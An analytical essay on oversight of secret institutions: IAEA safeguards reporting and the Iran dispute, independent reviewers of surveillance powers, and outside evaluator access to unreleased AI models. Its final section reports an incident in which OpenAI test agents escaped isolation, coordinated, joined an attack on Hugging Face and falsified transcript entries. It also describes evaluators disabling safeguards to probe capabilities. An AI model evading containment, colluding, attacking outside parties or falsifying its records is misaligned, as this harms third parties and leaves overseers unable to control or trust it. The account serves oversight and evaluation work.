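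It would help readers weigh such claims if the Agency stated how sure it is. In 2011 Amano told the Board it was "very likely" that Syria had built a secret reactor. Hibbs explains that the phrase was the top grade on a scale the Department of Safeguards had recently adopted, similar to one used by intelligence analysts at American national laboratories.

### An annual report without results

Each year the IAEA Secretariat sends member states a Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) on its inspections worldwide. The public gets a Safeguards Statement with the overall conclusions. In *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, compared the SIRs for 2000, 2010 and 2015. He found that the reports had gradually stopped showing whether inspectors met their goals.

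Inspectors had two goals in 2000. They met the quantity goal if they had done enough over the accounting period, usually a year, to conclude that nobody had diverted a "significant quantity", roughly the material needed for one bomb. They met the timeliness goal if they had checked often enough to detect a sudden diversion. The table shows totals of Heinonen's figures for enrichment plants, which can produce bomb material. The 2000 figures may not cover the same group of states as the later ones.

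| Enrichment plants | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under safeguards | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Inspections | Not in Heinonen's extract | 140 | 330 |
| Person-days of inspection | Not in Heinonen's extract | 766 | 2,274 |
| Quantity goal fully met | 6 plants | No separate figure | No figure |
| Timeliness goal fully met | 8 plants | No separate figure | No figure |
| Inspection objectives met overall | No combined figure | 11 of the 14 plants evaluated | No figure |

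Governments could see from the 2015 report that inspectors had spent about three times as many days at these plants as in 2010, but not whether the inspectors had met their goals. The 2000 report also analysed each missed goal without naming the plant or country. A missed goal shows where the Agency's assurance is weaker, though Heinonen stresses that it is not evidence of diversion.

Heinonen attributes some of the change to a new way of planning inspections. The Agency used to apply fixed criteria to each type of facility. Under what it calls integrated safeguards, it tailors its effort to the state as a whole and may visit some plants less often if it has found no sign of undeclared activity, so a score for each plant means less. In the 2009 explanation, the Secretariat defended its reports generally by saying that they cannot include every technical detail and that briefings fill the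 gaps.

Neither reason justifies dropping the results altogether. According to Heinonen, the Agency's guidelines still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for facilities and states, so it presumably still knows how many it meets. It could report that number for each group of states and explain why the results are no longer comparable with those from 2000.

Activity figures can mislead. A high number of inspections may reflect a state's cooperation, but it may equally reflect the size of its nuclear programme or the Agency's concern about it. In its reply of June 2025, Iran quoted the restricted SIR for 2024 to point out that it had hosted 493 of the 682 inspections in states without an Additional Protocol in force, and presented this as proof of its cooperation.

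These figures are now public because the Agency circulated Iran's reply, and it is hard to see what secret they exposed. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, had already recommended publishing the whole SIR, with more detail on each state's performance. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), he accepts that confidentiality matters but not that it should prevent anyone from holding states to account. The Secretariat may not be the main obstacle, since Laura Rockwood, a former Agency lawyer, said in 2015 that it had often proposed publication to the Board.

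### The Iran report of May 2025

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a comprehensive assessment of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, based on all the information available. Director General Rafael Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*.

The Agency concluded that three locations had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It also found no credible indications that Iran was still running such a programme. Iran quoted both findings in its reply, dated three days after the report.

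Iran objected most strongly to the sources. It claimed that the assessment relied on fabricated material from Israel, which is hostile to Iran and outside the NPT. This is a serious concern, because the Agency has admitted that it has limited means to verify such information independently. However, the objection does not explain the uranium particles at Turquzabad, and Iran did not deny that they were there.

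Iran also complained that the Agency had never raised several of the claims with it before, including one about uranium cylinders at Varamin. The Agency could answer this without revealing any intelligence by publishing the date it first put each question to Iran.

On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

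The SIR for 2024, as quoted by Iran, concluded that declared nuclear material in 31 states, including Iran, remained in peaceful use. This does not contradict the Board, because the conclusion covered only material that Iran had declared, while the dispute was about undeclared material and activities.

Experts disagree about who should decide that a state is in non-compliance. Findlay thinks governments on the Board should take responsibility for that judgement, while the Secretariat supplies accurate evidence and stays neutral. Hibbs saw advantages in a finding by the Secretariat, which would look less political. Hans Blix made such a finding on North Korea as Director General in 1993. Findlay's division of labour is better for a decision with such grave consequences, but it works only if the Secretariat states how confident it is in each fact, since most governors cannot examine the evidence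 themselves.

### Leaks of restricted reports

Restricted reports on Iran often reach journalists immediately. The Associated Press (2025) saw the report dated 12 November 2025 that same day. Grossi summarised the main points in a statement to the Board on 19 November, which the IAEA (2025) published, and the Board lifted the restriction a day later. The news agency also saw the next report on the day it was issued (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026).

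In November 2026 the Iranian news site Tabnak published what it described as the exclusive text of the IAEA's latest restricted report. Tabnak correctly added that an inability to verify does not prove that Iran diverted material to weapons.

Nobody has established publicly who leaks these documents. Every member government receives them and handles them under its own rules. Iranian officials have complained for years that confidential details of inspections reach the press. The complaint is fair, because a state that admits inspectors relies on the Agency's promise of confidentiality. But Iran's published reply to the May 2025 report does not complain about leaks, and Iran itself quoted at length from two restricted documents. More recently, Iran has attacked the content of the Agency's reports, demanding an end to "politically influenced reporting", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers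 Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

A leak gives an advantage to whoever chooses the first extracts. If the Agency published these quarterly reports on the day it sent them to governments, anyone could check the headlines against the footnotes. Governors would lose about a week to read them privately, but leaks have already taken away most of that privacy.

### Reporting without access in 2026

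The attacks of June 2025 ended most inspections in Iran, and new American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped them again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, reports that inspectors had just visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They had no access to any other declared nuclear facility during the reporting period, and Iran supplied no information about the state of those sites.

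The Agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. It aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had not verified Iran's stockpile for 17 months. It also did not know exactly where at Isfahan Iran had put a new enrichment plant, which Iran had declared the day before the first attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) covered the Agency's growing concern about that plant.

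On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that Russia and China, which voted against, can veto any action there. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in November Iran told the Agency that talks on resuming inspections could not continue while the American president threatened further attacks. The Agency again wrote that it could not rule out diversion of nuclear material.

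Officials have sometimes been more specific outside the formal reports. The Agency has said it believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to up to 60% remains at one site, although its June report gave no current figure or location. The Agency can honestly do both, since an official may believe something that inspectors have not verified. An overseer should record such remarks separately from verified findings, because people tend to confuse the two once newspapers repeat them.

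The June report is still a useful model for reporting without access. It lists what inspectors last knew, what they asked for, how Iran replied and what they can no longer confirm. In February 2026, the Agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan that had held highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but did not claim to know what the vehicles were carrying.

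### Who can check the Agency?

The Board can demand reports and decide what they cover. In November 2025 it asked for the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's uranium. This power is significant, but it mostly helps the Board check Iran's conduct rather than the Agency's. Governors who want to check the inspectors' work depend largely on the SIR, so the loss of its results also weakened the Board.

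The General Conference appoints an external auditor from a member state's national audit office to examine the Agency's accounts and comment on its management. The auditor can establish whether the Agency carried out the inspections it paid for, but does not analyse particles or decide whether Iran is hiding uranium. The Board could ask the auditor to check a sample of inspection files against the goals that the Secretariat reports as met. The auditor would need access to confidential files, but would not have to judge a country's intentions.

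States with satellites and spies can compare the Agency's conclusions with their own information. But a government that supplied evidence for a report cannot independently confirm it, and most member states have no comparable intelligence. The Agency can also check states' information. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Security Council that documents suggesting Iraq had sought uranium from Niger were not authentic.

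Outside analysts assess IAEA reports quickly when they can get the text. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) appeared six days after the report and before the Board voted. Analysts can use commercial satellite images to check a claim about traffic at Isfahan, but they cannot repeat a test on particles they do not have.

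People who have worked inside the Agency can judge its methods better than outsiders can. *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025), a blog post by someone who describes a long career in safeguards as a staff member and consultant, calls Iran's accusations of political bias unjustified but says that some of its points "ring true". One insider's opinion is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to dismiss all of Iran's reply as propaganda.

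### The closed archives

With access to the Agency's files, historians could test its old judgements against what later came to light. The files might show, for example, why inspections before 1991 missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. But in 2015 historians had little chance of reading them, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, an investigation by McIntosh and Burr for the National Security Archive, an American research group.

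In February 1996 the Secretariat proposed releasing most Board documents two years after the year of issue. The exceptions were the Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR), documents on closed deliberations, documents with a legal obstacle to their release, and any others the Board specified. The Board adopted a policy but never published it. McIntosh and Burr obtained the proposal from a source outside the Agency, and the adopted policy may differ from it.

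By 2015 the Board had released very few documents apart from reports on Iran. Even its meeting records from the 1950s were closed in Vienna. Researchers found some of the Board's closed records in national archives, including the record of a June 1969 meeting, which anyone could read in the United States. The Agency had no regular procedure for declassifying old files and limited each researcher to five consecutive days a month in its archive.

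Former insiders gave McIntosh and Burr several explanations for the Agency's closed files, including excessive caution, too few staff and fear that outsiders would misunderstand technical material. Protecting commercial secrets is a better reason, but it cannot justify closing every file for decades. The Agency may have changed these rules since 2015, so a researcher should ask for the current ones in writing. Leaving a disclosure policy unpublished is particularly bad because outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal breaks it.

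### How the chemical weapons inspectorate handles breaches

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, holds similar secrets because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Its founding convention has an annex on confidentiality. If there is sufficient indication of a breach, the OPCW's Director-General must promptly investigate, and in serious cases may waive a staff member's immunity from prosecution. The conference of member states appoints a 20-member Confidentiality Commission, which considers disputes between a state and the organisation over breaches.

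The IAEA has procedures for breaches of confidentiality but no comparable commission. Such a commission might have given Iran a place to take its complaints about leaks, although it could do little about a foreign government that passed a report to the press.

The OPCW's commission deals only with claims that too much information got out, so someone who thinks the organisation is hiding too much cannot appeal to it. A new inspectorate could have one commission handle both kinds of claim, so that the same people would have to weigh the harm of disclosure against the harm of secrecy.

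### What an inspectorate can publish

An inspected state already knows when inspectors came, where it denied them access and what they asked, so publishing these facts gives it no new information. These facts also rarely reveal how a plant works. The table lists what an inspectorate could release routinely and what it should withhold in each case.

| Fact to publish | What to hold back |
|---|---|
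| Date of the last visit to each declared site, and any refusal of access | Timing of future unannounced visits |
| Planned and completed inspections, and goals met, by type of site | Names of plants, and camera positions |
| Total quantities, with verified and estimated amounts shown separately | Exact storage places |
| Confidence in each main conclusion | Sampling and analysis methods that would help a state to evade detection |
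| Whether a conclusion depends mainly on other governments' information | Names of suppliers and their sources |
| When inspectors raised each question, and whether the state answered | Trade secrets in the answer |

Publishing results for small categories can help readers identify where inspections fell short. Heinonen's table lists only four reprocessing plants for 2000, and inspectors missed the quantity goal at one of them. A well-informed reader could narrow the plant's location down to a few countries, and a government planning to divert material might learn where checks were weak. The inspectorate could combine small categories and publish a year later, once it has had time to fix the problem.

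Whether to publish storage locations is a harder question. The June 2026 report, issued during a conflict in which nuclear sites were targets, named the tunnels at Isfahan as a store for highly enriched uranium. Knowing the location lets independent analysts watch the entrance by satellite, but it could also help an attacker or a thief. Unless a location is already widely known, an inspectorate should normally give it only to its governing board and publish the national total.

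## Publishing an independent judgement on secret powers

The IAEA interprets its own secret evidence, and most governments have to trust that interpretation. Some countries let an outsider with security clearance read such evidence and publish a judgement on it. The reviewer may be a single lawyer, a judge with a staff of inspectors, or a small board. Most reviewers cannot order an agency to do anything, so their influence depends on whether people who have not seen the evidence believe them.

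### From appointment to reply

A government usually appoints the reviewer and often chooses the subject. The reviewer and any staff need security clearance, which took about six months at the highest British level in 2016, or four if officials hurried. Once cleared, they read files, question officials and write a draft, which the agency checks for errors and secrets.

Many reviewers write a classified report and then negotiate a public version. David Anderson, a barrister who was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from 2011 to 2017, preferred to write one open document. Anderson (2016) explains in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* that he could have added a secret annex but saw little point, because the members of Parliament he was trying to inform could not have read it. A security check led to minor changes, and the government published the report without redactions.

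If a reviewer and the government disagree about a deletion, the government normally wins. The Prime Minister had the final say over publishing Anderson's report, and American reviewers cannot declassify an agency's secrets.

The government's reply is the weakest step, and in Britain it is largely a matter of custom. American law requires the reviewing board to tell Congress which proposals the government carried out against its advice. Australia's first Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, Bret Walker, complained in 2014 that the government had not responded to his earlier recommendations.

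| | UK Independent Reviewer | UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Australian Monitor | US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | One lawyer | Senior judge with inspectors | One lawyer | Full-time chair and four part-time members |
| Subject | Terrorism laws | Use of surveillance powers | National security laws | Effects of counter-terrorism on privacy and liberty |
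| Chosen by | Home Secretary | Prime Minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor | Governor-General, on the government's advice | President, with Senate approval |
| Term | 3 years, renewable | 3 years, renewable | Up to 3 years | 6 years |
| Early removal | No special protection in statute | Normally needs votes in both Houses of Parliament | For misconduct, incapacity or similar causes | Disputed in court |
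| Access to secrets | By convention | Legal right | Legal right, with power to summon witnesses | Legal right to agency records |

The Independent Reviewer depends most on goodwill. Anderson (2017), in *Shades of Independent Review*, recalls asking ministers to consider giving the office a statutory right to classified information and a deadline for laying its reports before Parliament, as in Australia. The 2015 changes widened his remit but included neither. Parliament also provided for a privacy board to work under him, but the Home Secretary, Theresa May, decided not to set it up and gave him another £50,000 instead.

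### Anderson's review of bulk powers

In 2016 the British government wanted to put four "bulk" surveillance powers on a clearer legal footing. These powers let the intelligence agencies collect large amounts of data, much of it about people they do not suspect of anything. The Labour opposition demanded an independent review, and the campaign group Liberty (2016) cautiously welcomed the idea. Anderson, who carried out the review, had about three months to decide whether the powers were useful and whether other methods would have achieved the same results. The government did not ask him whether the powers were proportionate, and he thought Parliament should judge that.

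He needed people who already had security clearance, so he chose Bob Nowill, a former technology director at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency; Gordon Meldrum, who had run intelligence at the National Crime Agency; and Cathryn McGahey, a barrister used to challenging secret evidence on behalf of suspects.

The team questioned about 85 officials and examined about 60 case studies, checking many of them against intelligence reports written at the time. Anderson made the agencies prove their claims even where earlier overseers had accepted them. He also asked for internal papers on how useful the powers were, including any that weakened the agencies' case. The agencies called the request unprecedented but handed over many unredacted papers, some describing failures. By early July GCHQ alone had spent more than 1,340 staff hours on the review.

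| Power | What it allows | Cases | Is there an operational case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collecting communications in transit, mainly overseas ones | 13 | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtaining records of who contacted whom, when and where | 25 | Proven |
| Bulk personal datasets | Keeping databases that mostly concern people of no intelligence interest | A selection from about 30 | Proven |
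| Bulk equipment interference | Hacking devices overseas on a large scale | Hypothetical examples and two narrower operations | Distinct, but not yet proven |

In one case, bulk interception helped to locate hostages in Afghanistan within 72 hours of their kidnapping. The content of intercepted messages then showed that the hostages' lives were in immediate danger, and soldiers rescued them. The team asked GCHQ why it had not used a warrant aimed at particular people. GCHQ replied that such a warrant was not practical in some places overseas and might miss parts of a message that travelled by different routes.

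Anderson's one recommendation was a panel of independent technical experts to advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and ministers. Parliament wrote it into the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. According to Anderson, nobody in Parliament challenged his findings on the powers.

### The American board's review of telephone records

Two years earlier, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had reached a very different conclusion about an American programme in which the NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. According to Free Government Information, thirteen senators asked the board for an unclassified report after Edward Snowden's leaks, so that Congress and the public could debate the programme.

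PCLOB published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* in January 2014. The board's five members had received classified briefings and documents. Officials had credited the programme with a part in twelve terrorism cases, and the board examined what the call records had added to each investigation.

The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, who had sent money to a Somali armed group but was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Otherwise the records mostly provided leads about known suspects' contacts, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work, or reassured officials that a foreign plot had no American connection.

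Three members concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis and should end. The other two disagreed. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a programme's value could not depend only on whether it had already stopped an unknown plot. Her objection is reasonable, since a safeguard may be worth having before it is needed, but the same argument could be used to justify almost any programme, however poor its record.

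The board's chairman, David Medine, explained the findings to the House Judiciary Committee within two weeks (Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*). In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of these records and let it query records held by the telephone companies instead. The FBI's director expected the new system to work at least as well.

In a court brief, the Brennan Center, an American law institute that supports the board, calls the report instrumental. The report probably helped, but a review group appointed by President Obama had reached a similar view in December 2013, and the leaks had already put pressure on Congress.

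### Why both verdicts persuaded people

British campaigners cited the American report as evidence that bulk powers do not work. Anderson accepted the board's conclusion but denied that it applied to Britain's bulk acquisition power. The NSA ran searches on only about 300 numbers in 2012, whereas MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its bulk communications data in 2015. The British data also covered emails and locations, and analysts could use it for more than tracing terrorists' contacts.

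The two reviews also set different tests, which matters when comparing their verdicts. The American board looked for a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Anderson set an easier test, asking whether a power had made a "significant contribution" to finding, understanding or acting on a threat. Some of his cases, such as the hostage rescue, would probably have passed the American test too.

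People who could not see the evidence had reason to trust both reviewers, because neither always agreed with the same side. In July 2014 the board dismayed privacy campaigners by finding value in a second surveillance programme, which targeted foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Anderson said in 2015 that the government had not made a good enough case for forcing companies to keep records of people's internet connections, and in 2016 he declined to call the case for bulk hacking proven.

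Readers could also check much of the reasoning. Anderson named his team and its members confirmed that they agreed with him, while the American dissenters published their objections. Critics of surveillance had asked for both reviews, which made it harder for them to dismiss the results.

The reviewers still depended on the agencies for facts. The British agencies chose the case studies, presumably favourable ones. Anderson partly corrected for this by demanding papers that were unhelpful to the agencies' case. Nowill's knowledge of GCHQ's systems made the team harder to mislead, though his past employment there could make a sceptic doubt his independence. A future reviewer could rely less on an agency's choice of cases by drawing a random sample from its own records of each time it used a power.

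### What reviewers could not publish

In September 2014, British ministers could not agree on whether to bring back a power to move terrorism suspects away from their home towns. They asked Anderson, who answered in six days after questioning the Home Office, MI5 and the police. He recommended restoring the power with limits. The government accepted all ten of his recommendations, though one or two only in part, and Parliament's human rights committee reluctantly dropped its opposition. But the Home Office refused to publish even a redacted version of the report. Anderson regrets this, because a reviewer may need to show that such advice rested on evidence rather than politics.

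An unredacted report can also leave out something important. When Anderson published his earlier study of surveillance law, *A Question of Trust*, in 2015, he knew that MI5 and GCHQ were collecting communications data in bulk. The government had not yet admitted this, so he could not mention it, and no redaction showed readers that anything was missing.

Lack of time also leaves gaps in scrutiny. Urgent requests from ministers delayed Anderson's planned reviews of several powers. By late 2017 nobody had reported on some of them since March 2015, and nobody had ever reported on two newer ones. After his successor left in October 2018, the post was empty for about seven months. Australia's Monitor faced a more serious threat in 2014, when the government introduced a bill to abolish the office, though it later dropped the plan.

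Ministers may also keep returning to a reviewer they know. In *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) examined proposals to amend a law that he had recommended in 2015 and helped through Parliament in 2016. His expertise was valuable, but someone with no stake in the original design might have asked different questions.

### How the American board lost its quorum

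In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's Democratic members. Travis LeBlanc had three years of his term left, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025). The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was about to leave anyway. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained on the board.

The Record reported that without a quorum the board could neither open nor close projects, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) notes that members had been reviewing a report on the use of facial recognition by the agency that runs airport security. The board had also lacked a quorum earlier. It had no members for years after Congress made it independent in 2007, and it lost its quorum again in 2017.

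LeBlanc and another dismissed member, Edward Felten, sued on 24 February 2025. They alleged that the dismissals were meant only to deprive the board of a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. A federal judge ruled in their favour on 21 May and ordered the government to let them return. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that order while the case continued.

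The dispute arises from a gap in the statute, which gives members six-year terms but does not say when the President may dismiss them. The appeals court's provisional view was that a law must restrict removal explicitly, Bloomberg Law reported. The members' lawyer answered in November 2026 that Congress had shown its intention to restrict removal by moving the board out of the President's executive office and deleting the clause that said members served at the President's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The court had not announced a decision when that report was published.

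The government's position has some merit, since Congress knows how to write an explicit protection and did not write one here. But the board only investigates and advises, so the President can control the intelligence agencies without controlling the board.

Its staff have continued to publish. In April 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702, they released a largely favourable report on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) reports that the staff found FBI searches for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that the bureau followed the latest rules 98.5% of the time. The commentator thought the staff's findings left little doubt that the administration was applying the reforms in good faith.

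The report does not justify that much confidence. Its figures may well be right, but no bipartisan board voted on the conclusions, and no dissenting member could tell readers what the staff had missed. On the contested question of which companies must now help with surveillance, the report relays an assurance from the Justice Department. A similar report from a full board in 2014 carried more weight because members of both parties had signed it.

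### The UN Ombudsperson and states' secrets

An international reviewer's work is harder because the secrets belong to many governments. The UN Security Council keeps a list of people it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State, freezes their assets and bans them from travelling. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an asset freeze on the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests to come off the list.

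The Ombudsperson normally spends four months collecting information from governments and two more talking with the person concerned, and then sends a report to the Council's sanctions committee. The Ombudsperson has had far more influence than an ordinary adviser since 2011, because a recommendation to remove someone from the sanctions list now takes effect after 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep the person on it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

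The Council urges governments to share classified material but does not require it, so the Ombudsperson's office has negotiated arrangements with individual states, more than a dozen by the mid-2010s. These set out how the Ombudsperson may read the material and what happens to it afterwards. Where no arrangement exists, the Ombudsperson may get only a bare accusation or an unclassified summary.

Unusually, a state that withholds evidence from the UN Ombudsperson weakens its own case. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, asked whether there was enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for keeping a person on the list. Evidence that a state withheld from her could not help meet that test. By contrast, when the United States refused to let the European Ombudsman read the bank-data report, the inquiry ended and the American position prevailed.

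This rule gives governments a reason to cooperate, but a dangerous person could come off the list because a state would rather lose the case than expose an informant. The state can also try to persuade the committee directly, using material the Ombudsperson has never seen. Even when the Ombudsperson has read the evidence, the state may forbid any mention of it to the accused.

Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012 after applying to the Ombudsperson. The Court of Justice confirmed the following July that the EU authorities had not substantiated the allegations against him. The public still could not read the Ombudsperson's reasoning, because individual reports go to the committee in confidence. Without these reports, outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions were good, even though they can count how many people leave the list.

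The post is also insecure. Successive Ombudspersons complained that the UN engaged them as consultants, without the protection its staff have. The post was vacant between August 2017 and July 2018.

### Terms that protect a reviewer

A treaty that creates a reviewer should state explicitly who can remove the reviewer and on what grounds, because the American court treated silence on removal as a reason to side with the President. Proven misconduct or incapacity would be suitable grounds, and a panel of judges should decide whether they apply. No single member state should be able to dismiss the reviewer or cut the office's budget during the reviewer's term.

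A single term of about six years is better than two three-year terms, because a reviewer who wants reappointment has a reason to please the people who decide it. If the single term were short, the reviewer would leave too soon after learning the job. Anderson did his most influential work after his first three years. The reviewer should stay until a successor arrives, but for no more than a year, because otherwise states that like a compliant reviewer could keep that person in office by failing to agree on a replacement.

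When a review board has empty seats, the remaining members should be able to finish and publish existing work. They should have to state how many members took part, so that nobody mistakes a staff paper for the verdict of a full board.

The right of access should cover the agency's internal assessments and failures as well as the examples it chooses to present. Refusals should be in writing. When the reviewer judges a claim made by the agency or a state, evidence that the claimant withholds should not count in its favour. The reviewer also needs technical staff who have clearance before an urgent inquiry starts, because a project could easily finish the work under inquiry while they waited six months for vetting.

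The reviewer should choose at least some of the subjects and be free to announce that a report exists, even if its contents are secret. The project could have 30 days to request deletions and would have to mark each one. If the reviewer thinks the public version is misleading, the treaty should allow them to say so. This would not have let Anderson reveal the unacknowledged data collection in 2015, but he could have warned readers that his account was incomplete. The project's governing body should answer every recommendation within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and publish its reasons for rejecting any of them.

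## Giving outside evaluators access to secret AI models

The reviewers of surveillance powers had to rely on files and officials, but someone reviewing a secret AI model can also test the model itself if its developer agrees. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep new models private while they train and test them, and they mostly decide which outsiders get access and how much.

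### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the evaluator receives | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's answers to prompts and tasks | That the model can do something | Whether a failure means that it cannot |
| Queries with safeguards off | Answers without the usual refusals and filters | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | Whether it is holding back |
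| Activations and weights | The model's internal calculations, and a copy to modify | Whether internal signals or extra training reveal more than the answers do | How the company trained the model and uses it |
| Documents, logs and staff | Training records, records of use, internal reports and interviews | What the model did in real use, and whether the company followed its own rules | Whether the records are complete |

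An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs only one query if the model gives correct instructions. If it refuses, the evaluator learns something about its safeguards but not whether it has the dangerous knowledge. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. With both safeguards switched off, the evaluator can see what someone who stole the weights might get from the model.

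The model may still fail because nobody has prompted it in the right way. An evaluator with the weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on similar problems, to see whether the ability appears. Activations, the numbers a model computes while working on an answer, can show that it has detected something it leaves out of its answer, although researchers can interpret only some of them. Neither method shows whether managers ignored a warning, so the evaluator also needs access to logs and people to find that out.

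### From queries to graded audits

The argument over access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, most outside auditors of leading models had only "black-box" access, meaning they could query a model and nothing more. The paper argued that access to weights and activations lets auditors mount stronger attacks on a model's safeguards, interpret its workings and fine-tune it, while code, data and documents help them decide what to test. It also asked auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers otherwise cannot tell how much to trust an audit that finds no problems.

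Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended queries as the necessary minimum because they show how a system behaves in practice, are easy to repeat, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since queries can often prove that a model is dangerous but rarely that it is safe.

In January 2026 two proposals addressed the argument by defining levels. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and define three levels, from queries with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information. They wanted to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

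*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This is the more useful scale for someone who reads only the conclusions. Neither proposal requires a company to give outside evaluators access.

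### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published in September 2025, describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of that post, says AISI had been probing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May, using tools the public does not have. The tests covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that summer, so the work began before either was public. Weekly testing lets evaluators check whether the previous week's fix worked.

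OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the British and American institutes had earlier tested its o3 model, as had private evaluators including METR and Apollo Research. It said it reports such findings "where possible and relevant", so the company chooses which findings to report.

Private evaluators had struggled to get this much access. In 2024 a member of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote in a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that it would be great if the American government required companies to let such groups test models before release.

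### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case of access to a developer's records followed an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

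OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains their findings and the terms of the investigation.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and added a question about whether the exercises had contributed. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked.

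OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators received about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

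The investigators tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any overseer with two sets of records that ought to match could run the same check.

The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

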